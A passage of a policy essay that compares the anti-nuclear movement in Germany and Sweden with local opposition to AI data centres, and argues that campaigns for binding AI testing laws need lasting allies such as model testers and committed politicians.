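Two accidents, however, are too few to give reliable odds. Unlike Chernobyl, German reactors had containment buildings, and they faced no tsunamis, so their risk was probably lower than average. But Germany is densely populated, and an accident near a large city could cost far more than Fukushima did. Some people would also pay extra to avoid one enormous disaster, even if smaller harms killed the same number of people over time. This preference is a value judgement, so a calculation of average costs can't refute it.

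It is even harder to put a value on the effects on waste and weapons risk. Closing a reactor stops it from making more waste, but Germany must still bury what it already has. The clearest link to weapons was the plant planned at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel. Years of protest led German utilities to give it up in 1989, but they sent their fuel to France instead, and other countries went on separating plutonium from it.

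Public pressure also made some reactors safer. In 1985 Sweden fitted its Barsebäck plant with a large filter so that operators could relieve pressure inside the containment building during an accident without releasing most of the radioactive material. Sweden equipped its other reactors by the end of 1988. West German plants added filters after Chernobyl, though Germany later closed those reactors. Opposition to nuclear power was strong in both countries, and they got a protection that American regulators declined to require even after Fukushima.

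Coal killed more Germans than reactors did, but its victims died one at a time, of ordinary heart and lung disease, and nobody could trace a given death to a particular power station. A ban reduces harm only if what replaces the banned activity is safer, and public alarm about reactors gave Germans little reason to ask what would replace them.

### Data centres or dangerous models?

Opponents of AI could make a similar mistake if they block data centres while ignoring where the work goes instead. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects, and calls these fights a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that New York was the first state to impose a moratorium by executive order. The order pauses environmental permits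 for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Like the local bans, it does not regulate AI models.

David Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself and that governments should control the chips. Chip controls would address the danger better than local building bans, because a developer of frontier models needs advanced chips wherever it builds. Governments would still need to agree on what the chips may be used for. The November results don't show that voters chose a pause or chip controls, since hardly any voters had a measure about chips or models on the ballot.

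### Different goals need different allies

People who wanted to stop a reactor benefited from allies who had no particular fear of radiation, such as customers angry about their bills or a state that set electricity prices. These allies were useful only until the plant closed or the price was settled, and they had little reason to care how safely other reactors ran.

Safer operation depended on engineers, inspectors and expert critics who knew what could go wrong inside a plant, and on an agency that could make the owner fix it. The experts also had to accept that the plant would run, which many opponents, including the local officials at Shoreham, could not. A lasting mandate required a political party that had something to lose if the law failed. The German Greens won a law, but it was meant to close reactors rather than improve how they were run.

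Advocates of binding AI rules may therefore have to choose between recruiting neighbours of proposed data centres and recruiting people who test models. Neighbours can help to block a data centre, but they have no reason to stay in the campaign once the developer builds elsewhere. Testers know far more about how models fail, but some of them work for AI companies or depend on those companies for access. They may join a campaign for compulsory testing and avoid one that would end their work. Neither group can keep a testing law in force after the public loses interest. That would require politicians in both parties who expect to lose support if they repeal it.
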